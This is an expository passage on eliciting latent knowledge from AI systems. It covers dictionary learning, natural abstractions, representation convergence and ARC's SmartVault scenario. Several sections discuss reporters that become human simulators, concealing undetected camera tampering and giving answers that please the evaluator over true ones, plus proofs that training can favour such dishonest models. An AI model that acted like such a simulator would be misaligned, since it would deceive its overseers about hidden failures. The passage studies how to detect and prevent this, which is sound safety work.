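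Less extreme disagreements are easy to produce. In the punctuation example, the directions of the single general entry and the narrow entry for commas have a cosine similarity of 0.82, which counts as a match under Leask and colleagues' threshold of 0.7. But the comma entry is active on only a third of the general entry's cases, so the similarity of their activity is √(1/3), or about 0.58, which is below the threshold.

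Suvorikova and colleagues allow partial matches between entries in different dictionaries. They weight each entry by its average squared activity, then calculate how best to distribute that weight among the entries of another dictionary. If one general entry splits into three equally common ones, a third of its weight goes to each. If a narrow entry has absorbed 20% of a general one, ideally 20% of the general entry's weight goes to the narrow one. The method describes how two dictionaries divide the same material, but it still requires choosing a measure of similarity.

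### Circles, curves and tiles

Some instability may arise because a concept isn't a single direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) show that Llama 3.1 8B arranges days of the week in a circle and colours on a curved surface. When they moved the model's activations gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the probabilities of its answers changed smoothly too, which suggests that the model uses the shape.

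Suppose a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle. The circle spans two dimensions, and no pair of axes is special. A dictionary with four entries, pointing north, south, east and west, can reconstruct any day as a weighted sum of at most two entries. Rotating all four by 20° gives a different dictionary that works equally well. A third dictionary could have seven entries, one for each day. If the circle has a radius of 1, the total activity per day is between 1 and 1.41 with either four-entry dictionary and exactly 1 with the seven-entry one, so the sparsity penalty favours giving each day its own entry.

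Bhalla and colleagues call this second arrangement tiling. They found that real dictionaries mix it with the first, so some entries respond to one part of a curve and others to much of it. As a result, no single entry shows the overall shape. They suggest that different runs find different but equally valid tilings, which fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable entries share a region.

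To recover the shape, Bhalla and colleagues look for groups of entries that are active together more or less often than chance would predict. The method found curves they already knew about and some new ones. They say it is unreliable when an entry takes part in several concepts, but consider it the best option until someone designs a better kind of dictionary. A translation would then pair human concepts with groups of entries, and "Tuesday" would correspond to a position on a circle.

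### Nested dictionaries

The best-known remedy for splitting and absorption is the Matryoshka autoencoder, which takes its name from Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train dictionaries of several sizes inside one another. In their main experiment, the first 2,048 entries have to reconstruct the activations alone, then the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536. The loss adds up the errors:

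- loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₅‖²

Here x̂₁ uses only the smallest dictionary and x̂₅ uses all the entries. A separate rule limits how many entries are active. If "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 entries and "short" is not, the smallest reconstruction would be less accurate if the general entry, "starts with S", were inactive on the word "short". Training therefore favors keeping the general entry active.

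With an average of 40 active entries per token, the nested dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter task, compared with 0.49 for a standard dictionary. It needed one entry per letter on average instead of three. But it explained 70% of the variation in Gemma 2 2B's activations instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train.

This is a large improvement with a small downside, and it counts against treating absorption as a fact about how the model divides the world. But nesting doesn't identify a standard unit. The five sizes are a design choice, and different sizes would change which concepts have to appear at which level. Two concepts within the same level can still absorb each other, since they enter the reconstruction together.

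Other remedies also change the training objective. *Tree SAE* (2026) builds a hierarchy into the dictionary. *C²R* (2026) attributes splitting and absorption to penalties that consider each input separately, and adds a penalty that encourages the autoencoder to use dictionary entries consistently across inputs. It reports less splitting and absorption, with no worse reconstruction. These results suggest that better training can fix many of these failures, but they don't suggest that it will lead every researcher to the same list of concepts.

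### Finer than linguists, and coarser

Models can divide things differently from people even when no sparse autoencoder is involved. Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, studied ELMo and another early language model, BERT. They trained a probe on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a phrase plays some role in the event a verb describes, but made it sort the "yes" cases into up to 32 unnamed groups. They then compared the groups with linguists' categories, using a measure of the effective number of groups that gives little weight to very small ones:

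| Task | ELMo | BERT | Linguists' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic roles, such as who acts and who is acted on | 22.35 | 18.70 | 8.73 |
| Grammatical links between words | 11.11 | 11.22 | 22.91 |

The groups were finer than the linguists' for semantic roles but coarser for grammatical links. Both models also separated small numbers, up to about seven, from larger ones, whereas the linguists' labels separate "three" from "third". The training objective rewarded the probe for using many groups, so the exact number of groups depends partly on the method. But the method alone doesn't explain why the groups were finer in one task and coarser in the other, because both tasks used the same settings.

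However, the semantic roles are recognizable in human terms. The linguists' scheme gives some of its labels a different meaning for each verb, and other schemes have finer roles like those that seemed to fit the models better. Linguists also disagree about how fine the roles should be.

### A choice of scale or a poor instrument

Much of feature splitting is like having a map of a country and a map of one of its towns. Both can be accurate, neither shows the "true" units of the land, and a traveller chooses between them according to the journey. The three base64 entries subdivide what the earlier entry covered, and both levels of description help to predict what the model will do. Two reporters, one translating with the coarse dictionary and the other with the fine one, would differ in detail without contradicting each other.

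In absorption, a general entry in the dictionary omits cases that have a more specific entry of their own. A reader who knew this could check both entries, but the gap isn't visible from the general entry alone. Absorption is better attributed to the dictionary method than to the lack of a standard unit, since it appears in artificial data with known features and nesting the dictionaries removes most of it. Differences between runs seem to have both causes, because some entries divide a shared region along different axes while others are concepts that one run found and another missed.

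Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task. This is sensible when a researcher can check the results, but in ELK nobody can, so we need to know when the choice of size could change an answer.

### When scale changes a yes-or-no answer

Suppose the predictor for the SmartVault represents three ways of tampering with the camera: cutting its cable, covering its lens and replaying old footage. When asked "Has anybody tampered with the camera?", a reporter outputs yes if any of the entries it reads is active.

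| Entries the reporter reads | Cut cable | Covered lens | Replayed footage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tampering", with no holes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Cut cable", "covered lens" and "replay" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Tampering", when "replay" has absorbed its cases | Yes | Yes | No |
| Both "tampering" and "replay" in the same dictionary | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Splitting makes no difference here, because the three narrow entries together cover the same cases as the general one. More generally, a reporter of this kind can answer a question correctly if some set of entries covers exactly the cases where the answer is yes. Dividing those entries further never breaks this condition, as long as the pieces leave no gaps, but merging entries can. If a small dictionary has one entry for both tampering and routine maintenance, that entry alone can't show whether a technician or a thief has visited. A coarse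 dictionary also can't answer a narrower question, such as whether somebody replayed old footage.

The second row assumes that someone knows which entries to read. In ELK, developers must infer this from labelled cases, and they may have labels only for cut cables and covered lenses. Training could then select just those two entries, since they fit every label. The reporter would then classify a camera replaying old footage as fine. With a single general entry, the same labels would lead to the right answer for all three kinds of tampering.

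A plain probe might also avoid this mistake. Suppose the activation for each kind of tampering is a shared direction g plus a direction of its own, as with the punctuation marks, and the activation for an ordinary night is zero. The separate directions are a for a cut cable, b for a covered lens and r for replayed footage. A simple probe can use the difference between the average labelled tampering and an ordinary night, which is g + (a + b)/2. It scores each labelled kind of tampering 1.5, replayed footage 1 and an ordinary night 0, so a threshold of 0.75, halfway between the labelled scores and zero, catches the replay. The probe still uses g, which a reporter that reads only the two narrow entries has lost.

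This example works only if the predictor has a shared direction for tampering. If different kinds of tampering have unrelated activations, the probe gives the replay a score of 0 as well. The probe could still be a human simulator, because a human simulator would fit the same labels.

Dictionary size can also affect how long a translation appears to be. Specifying one entry in a dictionary of 65,536 takes 16 bits, so a reporter needs only 16 bits to locate tampering if it is a single entry. If tampering has split into 200 entries, listing them takes 3,200 bits, more than the 2,000 bits assumed for the human simulator in an earlier example. A penalty on the reporter's length could then favour the simulator only because somebody trained a larger dictionary. If the entries share a direction, reading it directly would make the translation short again.

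Developers can test for some of these problems by training reporters on dictionaries of several sizes, and from several random starts, and comparing their answers. If the reporters disagree about whether the diamond is safe, the owners know that the answer depends on how the dictionary divides up the activations, and can reject the plan or investigate further. Reporters that agree the diamond is safe may still share a blind spot, because they all learned from the same labels.

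## Whether different learners arrive at the same concepts

Two sparse autoencoders can divide the same activations in different ways because their training doesn't single out one division. But some concepts, such as diamonds, people and cameras, may be natural ways to divide up the world. If so, a predictor could arrive at them on its own, and a reporter would only have to find which of the predictor's variables corresponds to each. This is the main reason to expect short translations.

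### Information that matters at a distance

John Wentworth calls his version of this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) divides it into three claims:

- abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains everything relevant far away from it
- human compatibility: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language
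- convergence: many kinds of learner use approximately the same summaries

A gear is made of many atoms, but to predict the rest of the gearbox, one needs only the gear's angle of rotation. Chaos helps explain why such small summaries are enough. When balls bounce around a box without losing energy, tiny uncertainties about their positions grow until the positions are unpredictable. The number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same, so a distant observer can use only these to make predictions.

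Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, separated the general claim, that many learners use similar concepts, from Wentworth's mathematical account of which concepts those are. They criticised the project's progress and its relevance to AI alignment. Wentworth has since published a sharper theorem with David Lorell.

### A coin and two batches of flips

The theorem is about latent variables, which a learner adds to its model to explain what it observes. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider a system with parts X₁ and X₂. They call a latent variable Λ natural if it meets two conditions:

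- mediation: Λ makes the parts independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)
- redundancy: each part alone reveals Λ, so H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are close to zero

Here H(Λ | X₁) is the average uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after seeing X₁.

Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin. One kind lands heads 80% of the time and the other 20%. Someone draws a coin and flips it in two equal batches. Anyone who knows the kind of coin learns nothing about the second batch from the first, so the kind of coin meets the mediation condition exactly. Whether it meets the redundancy condition depends on the size of the batches. Before any flips, the uncertainty about the kind of coin is 1 bit.

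| Flips in each batch | Uncertainty left after one batch (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.065 |
| 20 | 0.006 |

So each part has to be large enough to reveal the latent Λ. A weaker form of redundancy requires only that Λ be recoverable when any one part is left out.

If a coin could have any bias, Wentworth and Lorell count that bias as only an approximate natural latent. A thousand flips determine the bias only to within about three percentage points, so nobody can recover its exact value. Rounding the bias makes it easier to recover but weakens mediation, because both batches of flips still contain information about the discarded digits.

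### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose Alice and Bob each learn a model of the same system. The theorem assumes that:

- they divide the system into the same parts, X₁ and X₂
- they assign the same probabilities to everything that could happen in those parts
- each has a latent variable that makes the two parts independent

Alice can then be certain that Bob's latent determines hers, whatever Bob's latent is, if and only if hers is natural.

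The "if" part holds because Bob's latent must contain anything the two parts share, or the parts wouldn't be independent given that latent. Each part alone reveals Alice's latent, so the parts share it. The "only if" part holds because X₁ and X₂ each make the parts independent, so Bob could use either as his latent. Alice's guarantee therefore requires that each part alone reveal her latent. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, and they differ only in how they label the same information.

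The result holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately. Wentworth and Lorell's example uses two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin that could have any bias. Someone who sees the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether heads or tails was more common in the first. The theorem then implies that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most twice this uncertainty, or about 0.12 bits.

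In ELK, Alice corresponds to the vault's owners and Bob to the predictor. If "the diamond is on the pedestal" is a natural latent, the predictor's variables must determine it, however strange they are. This would give a reason for the translating function to exist, which Christiano and colleagues admitted they lacked.

However, the theorem doesn't limit the function's length or running time. Bob's latent might just be the raw footage in X₁, in which case translating it would mean working everything out from the footage, as a human simulator does. The second assumption is also doubtful, because the owners want a predictor that predicts better than they do.

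Redundancy is a more serious obstacle, because natural latents are facts that many observations reveal, and ELK is about facts that the camera conceals. If the video is one of the parts, it has to reveal where the diamond is, which video from a hacked camera does not do. A defender could choose other parts, such as the weight on the pedestal and the contents of the thief's bag. But the owners and the predictor would then have to agree about those parts, including how they relate after a theft that no human understands.

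The approximate version is also weak in the cases ELK is meant to handle. Suppose a thief hacks the camera on one night in 10,000. If two versions of "the diamond is on the pedestal" disagree only on those nights, knowing one leaves at most 0.0015 bits of uncertainty about the other, far less than the 0.12 bits in the coin example. A translation could therefore be nearly perfect by this measure and still be wrong about every hidden theft.

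### Notebooks at an information desk

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, also from 2025, deals with many concepts at once. In *Condensation*, Demski (2025) explains it by imagining an information desk where clerks answer questions from a set of notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps answer. When a visitor asks one or more questions, the clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching tag. A good set of notebooks keeps the fetched text as short as possible, whatever the visitor asks.

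Suppose two cameras each record whether the diamond is on the pedestal, which takes 1 bit, and 3 bits of detail that the other camera misses. Visitors may ask what the first camera showed, what the second showed, or both. The table gives the number of bits the clerk must fetch:

| Notebooks | First camera | Second camera | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for everything | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| One for each camera | 4 | 4 | 8 |
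| One for the diamond and one for each camera's own details | 4 | 4 | 7 |

No arrangement can answer the requests with fewer than 4, 4 and 7 bits, because the answers contain that much information. The last arrangement reaches the minimum for every request, so it is a perfect condensation. It also has a separate notebook for the diamond, although no visitor asks about the diamond directly.

Eisenstat proved that two perfect condensations of the same variables agree in the sense that a notebook combined with all the more general ones above it determines its counterpart in the other condensation, and vice versa. *A summary of condensation* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that any natural latent yields a condensation like the one in the table, and that the agreement result for two natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's. His theory adds a way to compare the separate pieces of two world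 models, but it still assumes that both learners start with the same variables to explain.

Perfect condensation is demanding because a single observation has to reveal every general notebook relevant to it. *Research directions in condensation* (2026) explores looser versions, including some in which each latent in one model corresponds to a small group of latents in the other, with no exact match. For instance, two people might summarise a random walk by recording its position at different times. None of the first person's records exactly matches any of the second's, but each can be estimated well from a few of the second's. This resembles feature splitting, and would make translations longer but not impossible.

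*Research directions in condensation* also gives reasons to think that the colours at different points of a visual scene won't satisfy even some of the looser definitions. For example, observations that leave out a tree's branch should still reveal the tree, but this works only if the tree is much larger than the branch. This matters for the SmartVault because its predictor learns from video.

### When a grid of weights is enough

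A linear translation would be short and quick to run. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* works out what developers could learn if one existed, even from people who make mistakes. Let x be something the AI does and o something people see. Then:

- λ(x) lists how strongly each human feature is present in x
- λ̂(x) does the same for the AI's features
- ε(o) lists how strongly people believe each human feature to be present when they see o
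- ε̂(o) represents the same beliefs in the AI's features

A matrix Ψ is a linear ontology translation if λ(x) = Ψλ̂(x) for every x. It is belief-compatible if ε(o) = Ψε̂(o) as well. People rate what they see by a weighted sum of the features they believe to be present. If a belief-compatible translation exists, and every λ̂(x) is a weighted sum of the lists ε̂(o), then people's ratings determine how good each x really is by their own values, even if nobody finds Ψ.

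For example, suppose an evaluator rates four pieces of code and overlooks a security hole in one of them. The ratings don't reflect any reaction to security holes, so they fit both someone who likes such holes and someone who hates them. If the developers add a fifth piece of code in which the evaluator notices a hole, the ratings become sufficient to distinguish the two, even though the evaluator still overlooks the first hole.

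The proposal is difficult to carry out because developers need ε̂, a model of what people believe, including their mistakes. In ELK's terms, this is a human simulator, but developers would use it to interpret people's labels, not to answer questions, which seems a good use for one. The paper suggests prompting a model to think like a typical evaluator, or using an earlier version of the model that might have similar blind spots, and calls this the most speculative part of the proposal. To serve as ε̂, a model would have to miss the same thefts as the owners, and for the same reasons.

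The paper also assumes that Ψ exists. It cites the success of linear probes and sparse autoencoders as evidence, but an exact translation has to work for every x. Even a simple translation may not be linear, such as the one between "mine" and "black" in Othello-GPT.

### Comparing models by their neighbours

Experiments can test whether trained networks converge. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as models improve, they represent the same data in increasingly similar ways, even if one model learned from pictures and another from text. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), the idea is that pictures and text are projections of one underlying reality, which better models come closer to representing.

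A common measure, mutual nearest neighbours, compares which items two models place close together. Researchers might give 1,000 pictures to one model and their captions to another. For each item, they list the ten closest others in each model and count how many appear on both lists. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about 1%. Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of items and gives a score from 0 to 1.

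*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to. Others question the measurements. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) showed that bigger models can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to what they represent. One reason is that researchers often report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other. Two models with 12 layers each provide 144 pairs to try, while two with 48 layers each provide 2,304, so a high score is more likely to occur by chance.

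To correct for this, they shuffled which items belonged together and measured how high the scores rose by chance. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the rise in CKA with model size largely disappeared after the correction, but the rise in neighbour overlap remained. As the models grew, they became more alike in which items they placed close together, but not in how close they placed them. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a more modest "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge only in these local relationships.

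In reply, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, showed that correcting a maximum over layers can itself remove the trend in CKA. They concluded that convergence at the larger scale remains an open question, though neither side disputes the agreement about neighbours.

Some of the similarity between models comes from their design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found an average CKA of 0.612 between trained models, but 0.864 between untrained ones with random weights. The paper concludes that learning makes representations less alike, and that the remaining convergence mostly concerns how models process their input, not how they reason about it. Untrained models know nothing about the world, so their similarity must reflect their shared design. A high CKA is therefore weak evidence of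 shared concepts, and the lower score after training doesn't show that the models' concepts became less alike.

### Translating vectors without paired examples

A stronger test is to translate between two models without using any information about which items match. Jha and colleagues (2025) did this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* with text encoders, which turn each text into a vector called an embedding. Their system, vec2vec, converts embeddings from different encoders into one shared space without using any pairs labelled as embeddings of the same text.

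The table gives results for translating from an encoder called Granite to one called GTE. The last two columns show how often the correct text's embedding was the closest match, and its average position in the ranking:

| Method | Average cosine similarity | Correct text ranked first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0% | 4,089 |
| Optimal transport, a standard way to match two sets of points | 0.85 | 0% | 2,680 |
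| vec2vec | 0.87 | 95% | 1.18 |

Vec2vec ranked the correct text first 99% of the time when translating to another encoder, GTR. The two encoders must share a great deal of structure for vec2vec to match their embeddings. This is the best evidence here that a translation can exist and that a computer can find it without labels.

High overall similarity can be misleading. In the middle row, optimal transport achieved a cosine similarity nearly as high as vec2vec's but almost never identified the right text. Its similarity was probably high because an encoder's embeddings all point in roughly the same direction, so even an imprecise guess is close to the target.

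### From shared geometry to a fact about the diamond

Matching texts is still easier than determining what a model takes to be true, and vec2vec's scores measure only whether it finds the right text. Suppose four statements form the corners of a rectangle, with their horizontal position representing their topic and their vertical position representing whether the model believes them. Flipping the rectangle top to bottom preserves every distance but reverses every belief. Real embeddings are less symmetrical, but a method that uses only geometry needs some asymmetry to distinguish belief from disbelief.

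*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that two representations can have the same structure on one set of inputs and differ elsewhere. Two models' representations might thus match for every ordinary night in the vault but differ when the cameras are hacked. The paper adds that matching can become nearly trivial if researchers allow too many kinds of linear map. With 1,000 inputs and 4,096 activations, for example, some linear map will usually turn one model's activations into the other's exactly, whatever they represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also argues that without a criterion for what a representation is about, researchers may mistake a chance correlation for shared content.

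Most of these experiments also used models trained on pictures and text that people produced. The SmartVault's predictor is a world model, which predicts how actions will change its surroundings. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes the hypothesis as largely unexplored for such models. A network that learned only from radio waves or the movements of molecules might need very different concepts, and experiments on text encoders can't rule this out.

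Wentworth and Lorell's definition of a natural latent implies another problem with human data. Suppose a thief replaces the diamond with a fake, and two journalists write that the diamond is safe before anyone notices. Either article reveals what people believe, and this belief explains why the articles agree, so it is a natural latent of the two texts. The diamond's actual location isn't, because neither article reveals it. Lewis's naturalness favours "diamond" over "what people believe about the diamond", but for a model that learns from articles, the belief may be the more natural concept. Several such models could then converge on the same human simulator.

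A defender can reply that a predictor trained on cameras and other sensors has different parts to explain, and that the natural latents of those parts include objects in the room. This reply is fair for the diamond on an ordinary night, but weaker for a theft designed to leave no trace in the sensors.

### Concepts that depend on what people need

Even learners in the same world may divide it up differently because they want different things from it. Commenters on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* point to differences between people, even though their brains are nearly identical. Traditional Polynesian navigators follow the apparent movement against the stars of an island other than their origin and destination, sometimes an imaginary one. Western sailors picture a map seen from above, and each group finds the other's method very hard to understand. American law traditionally gave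 landowners all the space above their land, but this changed after the aeroplane was invented.

One commenter distinguishes a "useful abstraction hypothesis", that small summaries are enough for good predictions, from a "unique abstraction hypothesis", that there is only one good set of summaries. The success of science supports the first. The second would much more directly imply that a short translation into human terms exists, but competing schools within a single science count against that hypothesis.

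Wentworth replies that learners don't all have to use the same concepts, since people on a tropical island may have no concept of snow. He claims that natural concepts are discrete, meaning that none is arbitrarily close to another. On this view, if two people both have an intuitive concept of snow, they have the same one, even if they would define it differently. This would explain how people learn a word from a handful of examples and how a concept can survive new discoveries. When microscopes showed that wood consists of cells, nobody concluded that the things they had called trees were something else.

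If concepts are discrete, a few labelled videos could help a reporter distinguish "diamond" from slight variations on it. But discreteness wouldn't help the reporter rule out "what people believe about the diamond", because that is a separate concept.

Another commenter expects "tree" to be a natural concept more than "justice", because the human idea of justice depends on instincts that evolved over a long time and partly by accident. "Diamond" is more like "tree", while "theft" depends on ownership and consent. The owners could therefore rely less on shared concepts by asking where the diamond is instead of whether anyone has stolen it.

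## What the hard cases imply for a solution

If every predictor shared natural concepts with people, the hard cases would never arise. Nobody has shown that predictors must, so we need to ask what the hard cases would prove. "ELK can't be solved" could mean three things:

- no known method works in every case
- no method can work in every case, including methods nobody has thought of
- there is no right answer to elicit

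More research might produce a method. If someone proved that no method can work, developers would have to settle for less or assume something about how their predictor reasons. If there were no right answer, even a perfect reporter couldn't help.

| Hard case | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The translation is longer than the human model | Penalties on length can fail | A reporter might work the translation out afresh |
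| Translating takes more computation than simulating a person | Penalties on computation can fail | The honest reporter may still be practical to run |
| The knowledge has no fixed place | Restricting where the reporter looks can fail | A reporter could read the whole state |
| Somebody grinds the diamond to dust | The question has no right answer | Narrow ELK excludes the question |
| Rival translations fit all the evidence | There would be no right answer if they disagreed about a plain fact | Nobody has produced such a pair |

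The first three rows show only that known methods fail. They can't show that no right answer exists, because ARC's game requires the builder to describe the honest reporter in each test case. Showing that no method can work requires either a theorem about a whole class of methods or a predictor for which no practical reporter is honest.

### Possible but unlikely

A method that fails in a possible hard case can't be guaranteed to work, but it can still be useful. If there is a 2% chance that the next predictor works in a way that makes the method fail, the method will probably succeed, and developers with nothing better should use it.

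But the 2% is the chance that the predictor is of the bad kind, not the rate of wrong answers. If it is of the bad kind, the reporter might miss every hidden theft, and the owners would get no warning during training. The risk also accumulates. If ten successive predictors each carry an independent 2% chance, the chance that at least one is of the bad kind is about 18%.

Nobody knows how much of the remaining difficulty of ELK comes from ontology identification, the problem of matching an unfamiliar probabilistic model to the human one. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues couldn't say whether it was 50% or 5%. Much of the rest concerned predictors that contain learning or goal-directed processes of their own.

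### Making the predictor use human concepts

Developers might avoid the mismatch by training the predictor to use human concepts. One proposal sent to ARC would reward a predictor for being easy to study. A predictor with recognisable parts for diamonds, robbers and sensors would then score higher. But training might produce parts that look meaningful and do none of the predicting. To prevent this, developers would need to measure how much each part contributes to the predictions, which takes better tools than they have.

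The main objection is cost. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, with a system that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. They find it very plausible that the second would cost much more to train. If gradient descent is a cheaper way to acquire knowledge than anything resembling human science, a predictor limited to human concepts will predict worse for the same money, and a developer who drops the limit will have the better product.

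Suppose an unrestricted predictor costs $100 million to train and a reporter adds 10%. Doubling the cost of the reporter raises the total from $110 million to $120 million. But if a predictor limited to human concepts needs three times as much training to reach the same accuracy, it costs $300 million even without a reporter. This is why ARC leaves the predictor unrestricted and relies on the reporter to translate its knowledge into human terms.

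The objection is coherent, but it depends on how much the restriction would reduce a model's performance, which nobody has measured. Language models already seem to do some of their most complex reasoning with concepts that people have words for, so they might lose little. AlphaZero's unfamiliar chess ideas suggest that a chess program would lose more. Developers could also agree to accept the loss together, though ARC wants a solution that doesn't depend on such an agreement.

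People might be able to understand what a predictor knows even if they couldn't have discovered it themselves. Christiano and colleagues imagine that aliens are simulating our universe and give us the code and a program that displays the result. Matching the code to familiar objects might take only a few years, even if discovering the rules would have taken tens of thousands. People could watch themselves walking around in the simulation, and the right match might be obvious once somebody found it. This is a good reason to doubt that a strange ontology makes ELK impossible, though it doesn't solve ELK, since nobody can yet say in general what makes a match correct.

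### Flint's argument about guarantees

In the 2022 argument that the mirror-image dog comes from, Flint tries to show that no method of automated ontology identification can work. Such a method, described earlier, would guarantee both safety (every "yes" is correct) and generalisation (at least one "yes" goes beyond the easy cases). Either guarantee is easy to meet alone, since a reporter that always answers "no" is safe and one that always answers "yes" generalises. Flint thinks meeting both would require knowledge of human values, which the labels don't provide.

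The argument relies on the idea that people extend concepts according to their purposes. For example, the organisers of a paragliding event distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones. Then a very experienced pilot from another country arrived without a local licence. Several ways of adjusting the categories would have been reasonable, and the organisers chose one that suited their goals.

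Repeatedly running the method on its own answers may never cover every case, as an example from one reply shows. Suppose a method can classify articles of up to 100,000 characters. A new rule removes a space from the end of a longer article and classifies what is left. Each round adds articles with one more trailing space. This can continue forever, but the method never classifies a longer article without trailing spaces. Flint agreed, and suggested requiring each round to solve a certain share of the remaining cases. That would repair the argument, but a proof that such a strong guarantee is impossible would reveal less about methods with weaker guarantees.

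Another reply is that errors build up. Suppose a vault has 20 actuators, each on or off, which gives about a million settings, and half of these are safe. If a method labels the safe settings one at a time and mislabels one in 1,024, it will make about 500 errors, and later rounds will treat these wrong labels as facts. Flint accepted that the safety guarantee probably has to be weaker.

Critics also pointed out that two possible worlds could agree on every easy case and differ on a hard one, so a safe reporter would have to answer "no" to the hard case in both. Flint objected that this reasoning would also rule out ordinary machine learning, since no set of cat and dog pictures proves which distinction someone had in mind. But ordinary machine learning comes with no guarantee against error. The critics therefore seem to have the stronger version, that labels for easy cases can't guarantee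 safe answers to hard ones without further assumptions. Flint claims no more than this about interpretability in general, and allows that people could still come to understand a network piece by piece.

### An obstacle that remains when translation is easy

Friedl and colleagues proved a result of this kind in June 2026. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives the value the model considers most probable. For example, a model might read measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and answer whether the sun was shining. A capable enough model that is in a position to guess correctly is honest exactly when it is truthful, so rewarding true answers looks like a good way to train honesty.

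Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty and makes no mistakes on the training set. A model could learn to classify code by whether it is correct, or by whether the engineer would call it correct. Both policies get a perfect score in training, but outside training they give different answers on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

This is the situation in their second theorem. The main step of the proof is that a model simulating the engineer is among the models that perform optimally in training, and a training strategy that does not distinguish between them may produce any of them.

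The theorem applies only under indifference, so it doesn't cover a penalty on length or computation. ARC's hard cases do, by describing predictors for which the penalty favours the simulator. Together, the two results show that developers need some basis besides answers in training for preferring honest models, and that the preferences tried so far can favour the simulator instead. Friedl and colleagues suggest future work on using a model's internals to give feedback.

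Friedl and colleagues assume shared variables in their proofs, so even a perfect dictionary wouldn't remove this obstacle. They also ask what it would mean, without that assumption, to answer honestly about a variable that matches nothing in the model, since there may be no right answer.

### Pointing to a cause instead of a concept

In 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) moved away from searching for an explicit translation. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* explains the new approach with two sensors, A and B, placed 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each reports whether its cell is alive. Scientists who don't know the rules of the game notice that B often fires 100 steps after A. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps, so chance alone would produce this pattern on 0.0001% of steps, but it occurs on 0.01%. The scientists suppose that some object travels from A to B, and call it a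 glider.

They then train a model to predict the sensors, and it happens to simulate the whole grid. They look for the reason why the model produces the pattern so often:

1. Start by treating all cells as independent. This predicts the chance rate of 0.0001%.
2. Add that the five cells of a glider sometimes appear and nothing gets in their way. This raises the estimate to 0.004%, which is still too low, partly because the argument ignores gliders that form later.
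3. For a new occurrence of the pattern, check whether those cells appeared and the path was clear. If so, a glider caused it.

An automatic search could in principle do all this without anyone learning what a glider looks like. For the vault, developers would look for the reason the camera usually shows a diamond and check whether the same reason applies to a new plan. They would not have to define "diamond" in the predictor's terms, so the length of that definition would no longer matter.

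The correlation between the sensors can have several causes, which complicates the method. Suppose gliders account for 99.99% of the correlation, and acorns, another spreading pattern, account for the other 0.01%. ARC would search for any explanation that covers at least 99.9% of the correlation in training but doesn't cover the new case. If the new case is an acorn, an explanation that leaves out acorns passes this test, so the method flags the case as possibly not a glider.

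The same strictness also causes false alarms. If a glider gun produces the glider, the usual explanation doesn't apply, because it includes how gliders normally form. The vault's owners want the diamond to appear on screen for the usual reason, but they may be happy for it to survive for an unusual reason, such as a new kind of lock. ARC acknowledges that a detector of unusual causes would be useful but wouldn't solve ELK. It suggests looking for the latest common cause of the two sensor readings, which would be the passing glider rather than the gun, but isn't sure this will work.

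The method could also flag every new case, because each has some feature that was rare in training, and one can always restrict the explanation to cases without that feature. ARC hopes to exclude such restrictions when the rest of the explanation doesn't use them.

Under this approach, an exact atomic copy of a strawberry is not a strawberry, because a copying machine caused its shape, colour and flavour to go together. The write-up defends this result by comparing it to an AI that is told to move a person but instead kills them and builds a perfect copy at the destination. Some people would accept the copy, so how the approach classifies this borderline case depends on a choice about what matters.

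### Two reasons for passing one test

The approach needs a practical way to tell different causes apart. Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* asks whether one always exists, and takes its hardest example from prime numbers. A number n passes Fermat's test if dividing aⁿ by n leaves a remainder of a, where a is a chosen number smaller than n. Primes always pass, and most other numbers fail. For instance, 15 fails when a is 2, because dividing 2¹⁵ by 15 leaves a remainder of 8.

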